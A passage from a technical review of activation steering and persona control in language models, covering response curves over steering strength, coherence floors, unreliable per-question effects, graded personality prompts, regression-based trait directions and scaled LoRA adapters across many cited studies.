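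The paper's limitations section describes the main claim as lower variance across prompts rather than "judge-invariant absolute calibration", and the evidence supports this narrower claim. A first test of the method's accuracy would take little extra work. The method already generates answers under the neutral prompt, and if the judge scored those too, they would provide the third level needed to check whether the scale is linear.

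## Measuring how behaviour responds to steering strength

Researchers can plot a response curve over several steering strengths to measure how behaviour changes with strength, instead of assuming the shape of that relationship. The curve also shows the strength at which the text starts to become incoherent, which limits how much of a trait steering can produce.

### Strengths, questions and samples

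Jin and colleagues test each setting of their controller on the same 20 questions, with ten responses per question. They average the trait and coherence scores separately, first within each question and then across questions. If the questions differed between settings, a rise in sycophancy might only mean that the later questions invited more of it.

Adding questions usually makes a curve more precise than adding responses does. Suppose the average sycophancy score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and responses to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 15. With *n* questions and *m* responses to each, the standard error of the mean is

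√(20² / *n* + 15² / (*nm*))

For 20 questions with ten responses each, this is 4.6 points. Doubling the responses per question lowers it only to 4.5, while using 40 questions with five responses each lowers it to 3.3 with the same total number of responses. Jin and colleagues compute their error margins by resampling the questions 2,000 times, which accounts for differences between questions.

The steering strengths tested should include zero and some negative values, and they should be close enough together to reveal a bend in the curve. Measuring only at 0 and 2.5, like comparing two opposite prompts, would not show how behaviour changes between the two points.

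### A floor for coherence

*Persona Vectors in Games* includes a typical rubric for scoring coherence. Text that isn't valid English gets 0, a rambling answer that "kind of makes sense" gets 50, and an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question gets 100. Judges are supposed to ignore whether the answer is correct, but a score of 100 also requires "no hallucinations", so they may disagree about how to score fluent fabrications.

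If mean coherence must be at least 75, the most that steering with a direction can achieve is the highest trait score among the strengths that meet this floor. Jin and colleagues found that the mean-difference direction reached 98.7 for hallucination and 89.9 for sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, but only 3.3 for evil. Their trained controller reached 71.5 for evil at the same floor. The model could therefore write coherent evil answers, so it was the direction that limited the score.

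A floor on mean coherence still allows some incoherent answers. The mean is 75 if every answer scores 75, but also if three answers in four score 100 and the fourth scores 0. A strength that only just meets the floor on one set of questions can also easily miss it on another, so it makes sense to leave a margin. Jin and colleagues chose the strength with the highest trait score among those that met the floor on ten questions, then tested it on ten others. The chosen strength still met the floor for one of three traits in Llama, two in Qwen and all three in Gemma.

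To compare steering methods, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target coherence and searches for the steering strength that produces it. The search starts with a range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint, 5. If the answers are more coherent than the target, it continues with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. After ten halvings, the range is narrower than 0.01. The paper then estimates the trait score at the target by interpolating between the scores at the nearest coherence levels above and below it. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the strength rises.

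Izawa and colleagues found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. Coherence also depends on the steering method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed coefficient degraded coherence at high settings, while two other methods preserved it over the whole range.

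### Coherent answers can still be worse

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring their perplexity on well-written text. These checks are useful, but they can miss a loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict this loss in their experiments.

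Testing the model on the task it is meant to do is more informative. *Persona Matters* does this with short-answer questions from school exams in science and English. It steers three models toward and away from seven traits, always at a strength of 2, and collects 100 answers for each condition. GPT-5.2 grades the answers using the exams' rubrics, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Steering mostly lowered the grades, but the size of the effect varied widely by model and trait. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward a trait changed the average grade by 0.172, and humor lowered it most, by 0.420. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the average change was 0.021, and none of the effects was statistically significant. The largest drop in gpt-oss-20b was 0.443, for evil. All three models were steered at the same nominal strength, but the vectors kept their original lengths, so some of these differences may come from the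 vectors' sizes rather than from how robust the models are.

The type of question also mattered. In Qwen3-4B, the average change was 0.261 for English questions and 0.070 for science questions. Answers about literature were especially sensitive, while those about transport through cell membranes hardly changed. A persona has less room to make an answer worse when the question calls for a few specific facts.

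Steering Qwen3-4B toward the opposite of each of the seven traits also lowered the grades, even when the opposite was "serious" or "factual". Some answers contained invented evidence, contradictions or leaked planning notes. Answer quality in this model therefore seems to peak near zero steering, although three strengths (−2, 0 and 2) are too few to show the exact shape of the curve. Anyone calibrating a humor setting for a tutor should plot tutoring quality alongside the humor score.

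### Why response curves bend

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain some of these effects with a simplified language model. A concept is a set of words, and the model has learned the exact probability of each word in every context. Let *M* be a word's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. Steering with a mean-difference vector at strength *α* multiplies each word's probability by e^(*αM*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

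Suppose a model is about to comment on a user's plan and can begin with "Okay" (*M* = 0), "Good" (*M* = 1) or "Brilliant" (*M* = 2). The last two count as flattering. With starting probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, steering has these effects:

| Strength | Okay | Good | Brilliant | Flattering words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 42% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% | 71% |
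| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 91% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 98% |

The probability of "good" first rises and then falls as the steering strength increases. A word's probability rises as long as its *M* is above the average *M* of the words the model would produce at that strength, and this average rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words peak in this way, and that words belonging to the concept peak later than other words. Only the words with the highest *M* keep gaining probability. The probability of the concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. They tested these predictions on eleven language models.

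When the effect of steering levels off, the model ends up choosing from very few words. A useful strength is high enough to favor flattering words but low enough to leave some variety among them. The middle of an S-shaped curve is close to a straight line, which may be why Feng and colleagues found that questionnaire scores changed almost linearly with strength between −1 and 2.

The context shifts the curve. If the model is already likely to flatter, with starting probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, "Good" peaks at a strength of 0.69 instead of 2.19. The same strength can therefore be too weak for one question and too strong for another.

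### Five traits of an agent

An S-shaped curve would make calibration easier because it never reverses direction. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found curves less suited to calibration in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The model acted as an agent that could use software tools. The study covered autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here means a willingness to try new approaches and accept uncertainty.

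To get the directions, Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders at different layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many thousands. Yap then wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts that called for more or less of a trait, and trained a ridge probe for each trait to predict from the features which kind of prompt the model had received. Finally, Yap used the autoencoder's decoder, which normally turns features back into activations, to convert each probe's weights into a steering vector.

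The test had 50 scenarios involving coding, research, communication and data analysis. In each one, the model had up to five turns and could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap ran every scenario without steering and under 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Instead of using a judge's trait scores, Yap counted tool calls and used the share of scenarios without any as a rough measure of breakdown. Without steering, the model already made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios, and when it did use a tool, it asked the user for help 78% of the time.

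The table shows the average number of independent tool calls (all calls except questions to the user) when Yap steered at every token. The share of scenarios without tool calls is in parentheses.

| Strength | Autonomy | Tool-use eagerness | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
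| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | not tested | not tested |

Yap distinguishes three shapes of response to steering strength. The effects of steering autonomy and deference follow an inverted U, growing with strength and then disappearing. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector raised independent calls by 1.01 standard deviations (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43), and nearly half of all calls ran code, whereas the unsteered model never ran code. At some strength between 3 and 5, the model stopped using tools.

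Yap describes a phase transition in tool-use eagerness. At a strength of 2, more scenarios than before had no tool calls, but at 3 the model used tools in most scenarios and spent 88% of its calls on web searches. Whether this is a sudden change depends on the measure. The average number of independent calls rose at every step, while the effect in standard deviations fell from 0.63 to 0.39 between strengths 2 and 3. These calls nearly tripled between those strengths, so the standard deviation must have grown about fivefold. With only three strengths above zero, it is also hard to tell an abrupt change from a steep one.

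The persistence and risk calibration vectors only suppressed behaviour. As steering strength increased, the model asked the user less often but didn't take other actions instead. Neither vector was a useful control at any strength.

These curves also depend on which tokens researchers steer. Steering toward autonomy only while the model generated its output had no significant effect, whereas steering only while it processed the prompt raised independent calls by 0.61 standard deviations. Yap concludes that prompt processing determines whether the model acts or asks, and links this to the recurrent layers in its architecture. In the coherence study of Qwen3.6-27B, steering only response tokens still had an effect, but peak compassion fell from about 80 to 65 and peak honesty from about 80 to 50.

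### An accurate probe that doesn't steer

The probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness used the same autoencoder at the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with *R*² values (the share of variation in the labels explained) of 0.795 and 0.792 on new prompt pairs. The two steering vectors had similar lengths, 22.45 and 23.84, and were almost at right angles. But only the tool-use vector increased the number of independent tool calls in a way that Yap counts as steering.

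Yap interprets the risk-calibration direction as a pattern that accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it. The comparison is unusually clean because layer, accuracy and vector length are nearly the same. But "causally inert" is a little too strong, because at a strength of 2 the vector raised the share of calls that run code or write files by 0.40 standard deviations. This increase would be significant in a single test but not after correction for the study's 35 conditions. The safer conclusion is that *R*² doesn't predict the response curve.

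### One agency axis

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that they mainly change a shared disposition to act independently, or "agency axis". The vectors had cosines below 0.09 with each other, so this is another case of very different directions having similar effects. However, most of the vectors come from different layers, which makes the cosines hard to interpret.

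A shared agency axis is plausible for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, but the persistence and risk-calibration vectors may simply have made the model less active. A model that never asks the user gets full marks on the autonomy measure, even if it has stopped doing anything. This is how the persistence and risk-calibration vectors got the largest autonomy effects in the study, 1.29 standard deviations each. They raised independent tool calls by only about 0.25, which was not significant, while the other three vectors raised them by 0.62 to 1.00.

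Another oddity of the deference vector is that steering toward deference made the model *less* deferential by the study's measure. The prompts defined deference as following instructions literally and avoiding challenges, but the study measured whether the model asked the user anything, so even a smooth response curve can describe a different behaviour from the one in its label.

### Traits with no room to rise

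The trait score can't exceed 100, so a trait that scores 90 without steering can gain at most 10 points. In Zeng and colleagues' study of 53 traits, this ceiling separates most of the traits that steering can strengthen from those it can't. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at six strengths from 0 to 2.5 and at several layers, and compared the unsteered score *B* with the gain *Δ* between strengths 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers.

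Natural traits, as before, have a *B* of at least 70 and a *Δ* of at most 10. Zeng and colleagues divide the rest into two groups:

- A trait is steerable if *B* is below 70, *Δ* is at least 10 and the score tends to rise with the strength at one or more layers.
- It is intractable if *B* is below 70 and *Δ* is at most 10, or if the model won't produce usable examples.

The traits come from four domains. Clinician traits include empathy and premature reassurance, generic traits include sycophancy and the Big Five, teaching traits apply to elementary school, and agentic traits describe how a model carries out tasks. Each cell gives the numbers of steerable, natural and intractable traits, followed by the mean gain in points.

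| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1, gain 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1, gain 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0, gain 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4, gain 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0, gain 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0, gain 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0, gain 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0, gain 2.4 |

The generic traits of gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model refused to produce examples of evil.

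Zeng and colleagues argue that models show by default what training rewarded, and that steering mostly brings out deviations from it. In Qwen, the traits with the largest gains were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and emotional enmeshment with the user. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable. Six of these were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance, was not, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits qualified as natural.

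Small gains in natural traits don't show that steering has little effect on them, because these traits start high and have less room to rise. In gpt-oss-20b, optimism started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points, which is 43% of the 24 points available. A trait that rose from 20 to 54 would gain more than three times as many points, but about the same share of those available. Zeng and colleagues also didn't systematically test negative strengths, and empathy or resourcefulness could still fall steeply when steered negatively. Anyone calibrating a natural trait should measure negative strengths first.

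Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. With five layers, a trait that gains 40 points at one layer and none at the others has an average gain of 8, and counts as intractable if it starts below 70. The labels are otherwise fairly stable. Moving the cutoff for *B* to 65 or 75 changed none of them, and moving the cutoff for *Δ* to 5 or 15 changed at most ten per model.

The unsteered score alone predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of this agreement follows from the definitions, which use the same cutoff of 70. The unsteered score is still a quick way to decide which traits are worth measuring in full.

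### What happens to pairs of traits

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen toward each of the 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits, with both directions at a strength of 2.5 and the same layer. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its highest score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

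| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only pairs of steerable traits were destructive, so a trait that the model shows without steering seems to stabilize the combination. But Qwen has only three such natural traits in the generic domain, and all 51 pairs in the first two rows contain at least one of them, so the pattern could be peculiar to those three.

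Another limitation is that some destructive pairs may have failed because the total push was too large rather than because the traits are incompatible. Two vectors combined usually produce a larger push than either alone, and a strength of 2.5 was already the maximum in the single-trait tests. Testing the pairs at lower strengths would distinguish between the two explanations.

### One vector for four tasks

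Changing the steering strength can change which behavior appears, as well as how much of it appears. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers for that task alone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

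The experiments test two claims that Olah distinguishes in the linear representation hypothesis: that length along a direction measures the intensity of one concept, and that adding vectors combines their concepts. The first vector is a counterexample to the claim about length, and the second pair is a counterexample to the claim about addition, so neither claim holds as a general rule about directions that steer a model.

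The three-word example shows a mild version of the first result, since steering along one direction makes "Good" the most likely word at a strength of 2 and "Brilliant" at 4. Those words are degrees of the same trait, but Hewitt's tasks have no such order, so a larger strength can't correspond to a greater degree of any trait.

One objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way. A vector has thousands of adjustable entries, and the layers after it are nonlinear, so it may not be surprising that an optimizer can find one that does this. A sycophancy direction from a two-pole contrast wasn't optimized to switch tasks, and the experiments don't show how often ordinary directions do anything similar. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" direction, that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and that trained vectors often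 steer better than mean differences.

The objection still seems right. The experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The nearly straight curves for nine of Feng and colleagues' ten directions are still good evidence about those directions over the range tested. But Hewitt's result is a reason to score a few unrelated behaviors at each strength, to see whether the vector has started to do something else.

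### Questions that move the wrong way

Even a smooth response curve may describe very few of the individual questions. If steering raises the trait score by 30 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the mean rises by 10 points, just as it would if the score rose by 10 on every question.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation closely. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, and steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they took the model's logit (its raw score) for the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They fitted a line to these differences against steering strength and used its slope to measure how well steering worked.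 If the difference rises from −1 to 2 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1.5.

The slopes varied widely within every set, and every set included some negative slopes. In several sets, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they extracted the vectors. Averaging the results over both answer orders hides this bias.

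Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test with 36 of these behaviors in Llama-2-7B. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. They also built vectors from seven types of prompts, which gave quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. No prompt type was clearly more reliable than the others.

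The training examples were more informative. For each example, Braun and colleagues subtracted the activation for the undesired answer from the one for the desired answer. When these differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for desired and undesired answers overlapped little along the steering direction. Both checks use activations already collected during extraction, so researchers can use them to rule out a poor direction before measuring a response curve. In the related thesis, Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

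*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by cause. In the most common type, the prompt's activation has a negative projection onto the steering direction, which is interpreted as a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. This interpretation is doubtful for personality traits, because a projection of zero has no fixed meaning and a negative projection may only indicate a low level of the trait. In another type, which made up 10% to 27% of failures, the activations were so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect. In these cases, steering at a neighboring layer may help.

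Another response is to choose the strength separately for each prompt. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) samples strengths from a probability distribution that depends on how similar the steering vector is to a concept vector for the prompt. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that the best strength varies with the context, but a single curve of behaviour against strength no longer describes the intervention.

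The studies by Tan and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues measured the choice between two short answers, so their percentages may not apply to judge scores for whole responses. Jin and colleagues' design can provide the equivalent percentages for judge scores without any additional responses. If responses to one question have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of ten responses has a standard error of 15 / √10, or 4.7 points. That is precise enough to plot a separate curve for each of the 20 questions and count how many fall when the average rises.

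## Using several trait levels instead of two

The response curves in the previous section cover many steering strengths, but the directions mostly come from two extreme prompts. Researchers can also include intermediate trait levels by wording a prompt at several intensities, labeling examples with continuous trait scores, or training a change to the model's weights and applying it at several scales. Graded prompts produce answers at ordered levels of a trait without access to the model's activations. Labeled examples help turn projections into trait readings, and researchers can vary the scale of a weight change continuously to control the trait.

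### Prompts with nine levels

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for nine levels of each Big Five trait. They started with pairs of opposite adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the traits, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and extended the list to 104. Qualifiers set the level, so a prompt can describe the model as extremely silent, very silent, silent, a bit silent, neither silent nor talkative, a bit talkative, and so on up to extremely talkative.

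They combined each of the nine levels with 50 short biographies, which mention things like a favorite holiday, to make 450 simulated people for each trait. A model played each person and rated 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", on a five-point scale. It saw one statement at a time, so it couldn't match its answers to earlier ones.

Serapio-García and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the ranks of the numbers, to check whether scores rose with the requested trait level. The correlation is 1 if a higher requested level always goes with a higher score, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. For 11 of the 12 models, the correlation averaged over the five traits was at least 0.80.

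A rank correlation can be high even when the effect is very small. If the nine levels produced scores that rose in steps of 0.1 from 2.0 to 2.8, the correlation would be perfect, but the scores would cover only a fifth of the range from 1 to 5. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can differ by at most 4. The difference averaged 3.67 in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model with a known size, and only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

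Small models did even worse when the prompt set all five traits at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also set the other four traits to extreme levels.

The requested levels also showed up in free text. Four of the larger models wrote social media updates for the same simulated people, and a tool that estimates personality from text rated the updates. Each model's average rank correlation between requested level and rating was between 0.68 and 0.82. The weakest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, which had the widest range on the questionnaire. The other three models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for openness.

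### Numbers in the prompt

Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, wrote the trait level into the prompt as a number. Their method, Big5-Scaler, defines a trait, describes the behavior that goes with it and assigns the trait a value, such as 70 out of 100. A "simple" prompt describes only the five traits, a "specific" prompt describes six narrower facets of each trait, and a "simspec" prompt includes both.

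They raised one trait in steps of 10, kept the other four at 50, and gave the model two personality questionnaires at each step. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the requested values and the scores, which measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line. Three models, three kinds of prompt, five traits and two questionnaires give 90 correlations, and 74 of them were above 0.85. Of the other 16, 12 came from Llama-3-8B. These include its weakest results:

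| Trait and questionnaire | Simple | Specific | Simspec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, Big Five Inventory | 0.486 | 0.823 | 0.767 |
| Openness, IPIP-NEO-120 | −0.235 | 0.893 | 0.558 |
| Conscientiousness, Big Five Inventory | 0.814 | 0.700 | 0.888 |
| Conscientiousness, IPIP-NEO-120 | 0.737 | 0.032 | 0.822 |

The specific prompt improved openness but made conscientiousness worse, with a correlation of 0.700 on one questionnaire and almost none on the other. The simspec prompt improved both traits on both questionnaires, although openness reached only 0.558 on one of them. Each correlation comes from only about ten scores, so a few odd answers can change it a lot. But openness seems to be difficult more generally, since Handa and colleagues found it uniquely challenging with prompting, fine-tuning and steering.

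Requesting the maximum level of a trait can also fail to raise it. When Cho and Cheong asked Alpaca-7B, an older model, for a neuroticism of 100, it scored 2.73 out of 5 with the simple prompt, compared with 3.01 without a personality prompt. They suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger. However, neuroticism followed the requested values closely in their three newer models, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.99, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

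A model can miss the requested values even when the correlation is perfect, because correlation ignores a scale's unit and zero. Cho and Cheong measured these errors in a separate test with random values for all five traits. Errors were usually smallest when the prompt used a scale up to 10 rather than a finer one up to 25, 50 or 100.

The models also imitated 17 graduate students, whose questionnaire scores were included in the prompt. The root mean square error was about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for random profiles. If these errors are on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5, they are very large. A model that scored 3 on every trait could never be wrong by more than 2, and would usually be much closer.

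Judge models had trouble recognizing trait levels in conversations between two differently prompted models. When asked which speaker showed more of a trait, or whether the two were about equal, they scored between 35 and 47 out of 100, where guessing would give 33.

### An order without equal steps

Worded levels numbered from 1 to 9 form an ordinal scale, so the step from "a bit talkative" to "talkative" may be much larger or smaller than the step from "very talkative" to "extremely talkative". Spearman's correlation can't detect this because it uses only the order of the levels, and renumbering the last three 20, 50 and 1,000 wouldn't change it. Steps in numeric prompts may also be unequal, even though the numbers are evenly spaced. A language model processes the number as text, so going from 40 to 50 isn't guaranteed to have the same effect as going from 80 to 90.

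Unequal steps between levels matter less if researchers also record the activations. Suppose five worded levels give average projections at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.85 and 1 of the way between the poles. Researchers can plot the trait scores against these measured positions instead of the level numbers. The wording then only has to spread the answers out, and if it leaves a large gap, such as the one between 0.1 and 0.5, they can write another prompt to fill it.

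### Fictional characters with trait scores

Another way to get intermediate levels is to collect many characters and measure how much of the trait each one has. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells did this with 406 fictional characters. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character and briefly explained every answer. For "I feel little concern for others", it disagreed as Tony Soprano, citing loyalty to family and friends, and strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

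Frising and Balcells then put each description into a prompt and asked the model ten questions. Some questions left room for personality, like one about a difficult decision, and others left hardly any, like one about the primary colors. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token and the average activations over the prompt and over the response.

For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score *s* and fitted a linear regression:

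*s* = *w* · *a* + *b* + error

Here *a* is the averaged activation, *b* is a constant, and the weights *w* are the trait direction. Averaging removes much of what sets Tony Soprano apart from equally agreeable characters. Characters at every level help determine the direction, whereas a two-pole contrast would use only the most and least agreeable ones.

A close fit wouldn't show that the model represents the trait linearly. Each trait has ten items scored from 1 to 5, which give at most 41 different totals, so each regression has at most 41 averaged activations. Each activation has 8,192 entries, so a regression can almost always reproduce 41 scores exactly, just as a probe can separate randomly labeled answers. The directions therefore need to be tested on new data.

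For this test, Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives associated with high or low levels of each trait. The projections separated the two groups cleanly, most clearly in the middle to late layers. The directions therefore capture more than the wording of the questionnaire. But this test again has only two levels. The qualifiers of Serapio-García and colleagues could make it graded, in which case the projection should rise steadily from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative". Another graded test would be to predict the scores of characters left out of the regression.

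### A good reading scale can be a poor control

To test steering, Frising and Balcells showed the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that fit it best. With the direction from the prompt averages, stronger steering toward extraversion produced more extraverted choices over the whole range. The choices changed in steps, as expected when a statement is either picked or not, but the steps came at uneven intervals of steering strength. The direction from the response averages gave more gradual changes but was less reliable, and the one from the last prompt token didn't steer reliably at all.

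The effect disappeared when the prompt also described an extraverted character. The model's choices then matched the description at every steering strength. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, though Frising and Balcells judged these by reading rather than scoring them. They point out that personality may be hard to see in such answers. Naming the primary colors, for instance, leaves little room to show extraversion.

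Reading and control differ partly because the regression is fitted only to predict the scores, regardless of what later layers do with the activation. Adding the vector *w* / (*w* · *w*) to an activation always raises the predicted score by exactly one point, since *w* · *w* / (*w* · *w*) = 1, even if the text doesn't change.

A regression, like the logistic probe for flattery, relies most on entries that follow the scores with little noise. Some of these entries may only reflect that the prompt described someone outgoing, and changing them would do little to make the text more extraverted.

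The probes in *The Steerable Self* may have failed for this reason, since adding the mean difference in the same models had a graded effect in both directions. But a simpler explanation for why the character description outperformed the vector is that Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the final input token, whereas the model can attend directly to the description when generating every token of the answer. Steering at every response token might work better.

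Continuous scores can also be used to train a trait control directly. *PsychAdapter* (2024) uses a separate model to estimate Big Five scores from text, and adds small trained components to a language model. These components take such scores as input, so a user can request a high value for one trait and a low value for another. They are trained to make the model generate text that fits the scores, so they have to affect its output rather than only detect the trait.

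### Trained weights as a dial

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from *W*₀ to *W*₀ + Δ*W*. After training, one can apply only part of this change, or more than all of it:

*W*′ = *W*₀ + *λ*Δ*W*

A scale *λ* of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fully trained one, so a single training run is enough to produce every level. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) uses the same formula to test ten scales of an adapter without retraining it. *Personality Vector* (2025) applies the idea to personality by fine-tuning models on Big Five traits and using the differences in their weights.

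A low-rank adapter represents Δ*W* as the product of two thin matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to train and store. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a full Δ*W* has 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the two thin matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many.

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) trained ten such adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each Big Five trait. Each adapter started from a "constitution", a short first-person text instructing the model to be high or low on one trait and not to vary on the others. A larger model wrote pairs of answers, one that fit the constitution and one that didn't, and training made the smaller model more likely to produce the one that fit. In a second stage, they trained the smaller model on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself.

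Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each adapter moved its trait "largely monotonically with scale", so a larger *λ* nearly always produced a larger effect. *LARA* (2026) found a similar pattern with adapters trained mostly on code, where perplexity moved steadily from its original value to its trained value as the scale went from 0 to 1.

A monotonic effect needn't be proportional. Doubling *λ* doubles the change in the weights, but those weights act through many nonlinear layers, and the judge's scale has limits. Baines and colleagues' judge rated traits from −4 to 4, and the original Llama-3.1-8B already scored 2 on openness, so an adapter could raise that score by at most 2 points but lower it by up to 6. If setting *λ* to 1 raised it by 1.5 points, setting *λ* to 2 couldn't raise it by 3. The results support using *λ* to produce ordered trait levels, but they don't establish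 a range over which equal changes in *λ* have equal effects.

Changing the scale can also change an answer in odd ways. Baines and colleagues tried the method, with mixed results, on a model trained only on text from before 1930. They asked it how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. Without an adapter, the model gave long-winded advice about finding a counter-attraction, such as hunting or fishing. With the conscientiousness suppressor at a scale of 1.5, it rambled about how much it disliked being disturbed, and at a scale of 2 it answered only "by not going back."

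A negative *λ* inverts an adapter. Gemma-3-27B tends to become desperate when it can't solve a puzzle, and an inverted neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect on this tendency as the neuroticism suppressor. But inverting an adapter doesn't shift a trait equally far in the opposite direction. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), an anonymous rerun on Qwen3.5-4B, added differences between adapters at scales of 2 and −2, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. Conscientiousness started at about 5.6. The positive scale raised it by about 0.8 points, 58% of the distance to the maximum, and the negative scale lowered it by about 3.4 points, 73% of the distance to the minimum.

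A high starting score doesn't always explain why a trait fails to rise. In the same rerun, ten adapters for adjectives related to high conscientiousness had no average effect on the trait, which at first looked like a ceiling effect. But a single adapter trained for the whole trait raised the score by 35% of the remaining distance to the maximum.

Two adapters combine by addition:

*W*′ = *W*₀ + *λ*₁Δ*W*₁ + *λ*₂Δ*W*₂

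When Baines and colleagues combined a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier in Llama, both traits ended up close to the levels each adapter had produced on its own. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

Moderate scales preserved performance on capability tests. With five adapters applied at once to Llama-3.1-8B, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, usually dropped little until the scales added up to about 2. Beyond that, losses became more likely but depended on the adapters, and larger models withstood stronger changes. Handa and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, produced the strongest traits of their three methods but degraded task performance.

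Training itself can also shift a model's character. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with a constitution instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. The adapter still changed how often Llama apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Without comparing a trait amplifier to a control adapter at the same scale, researchers may attribute side effects of the training to the trait.

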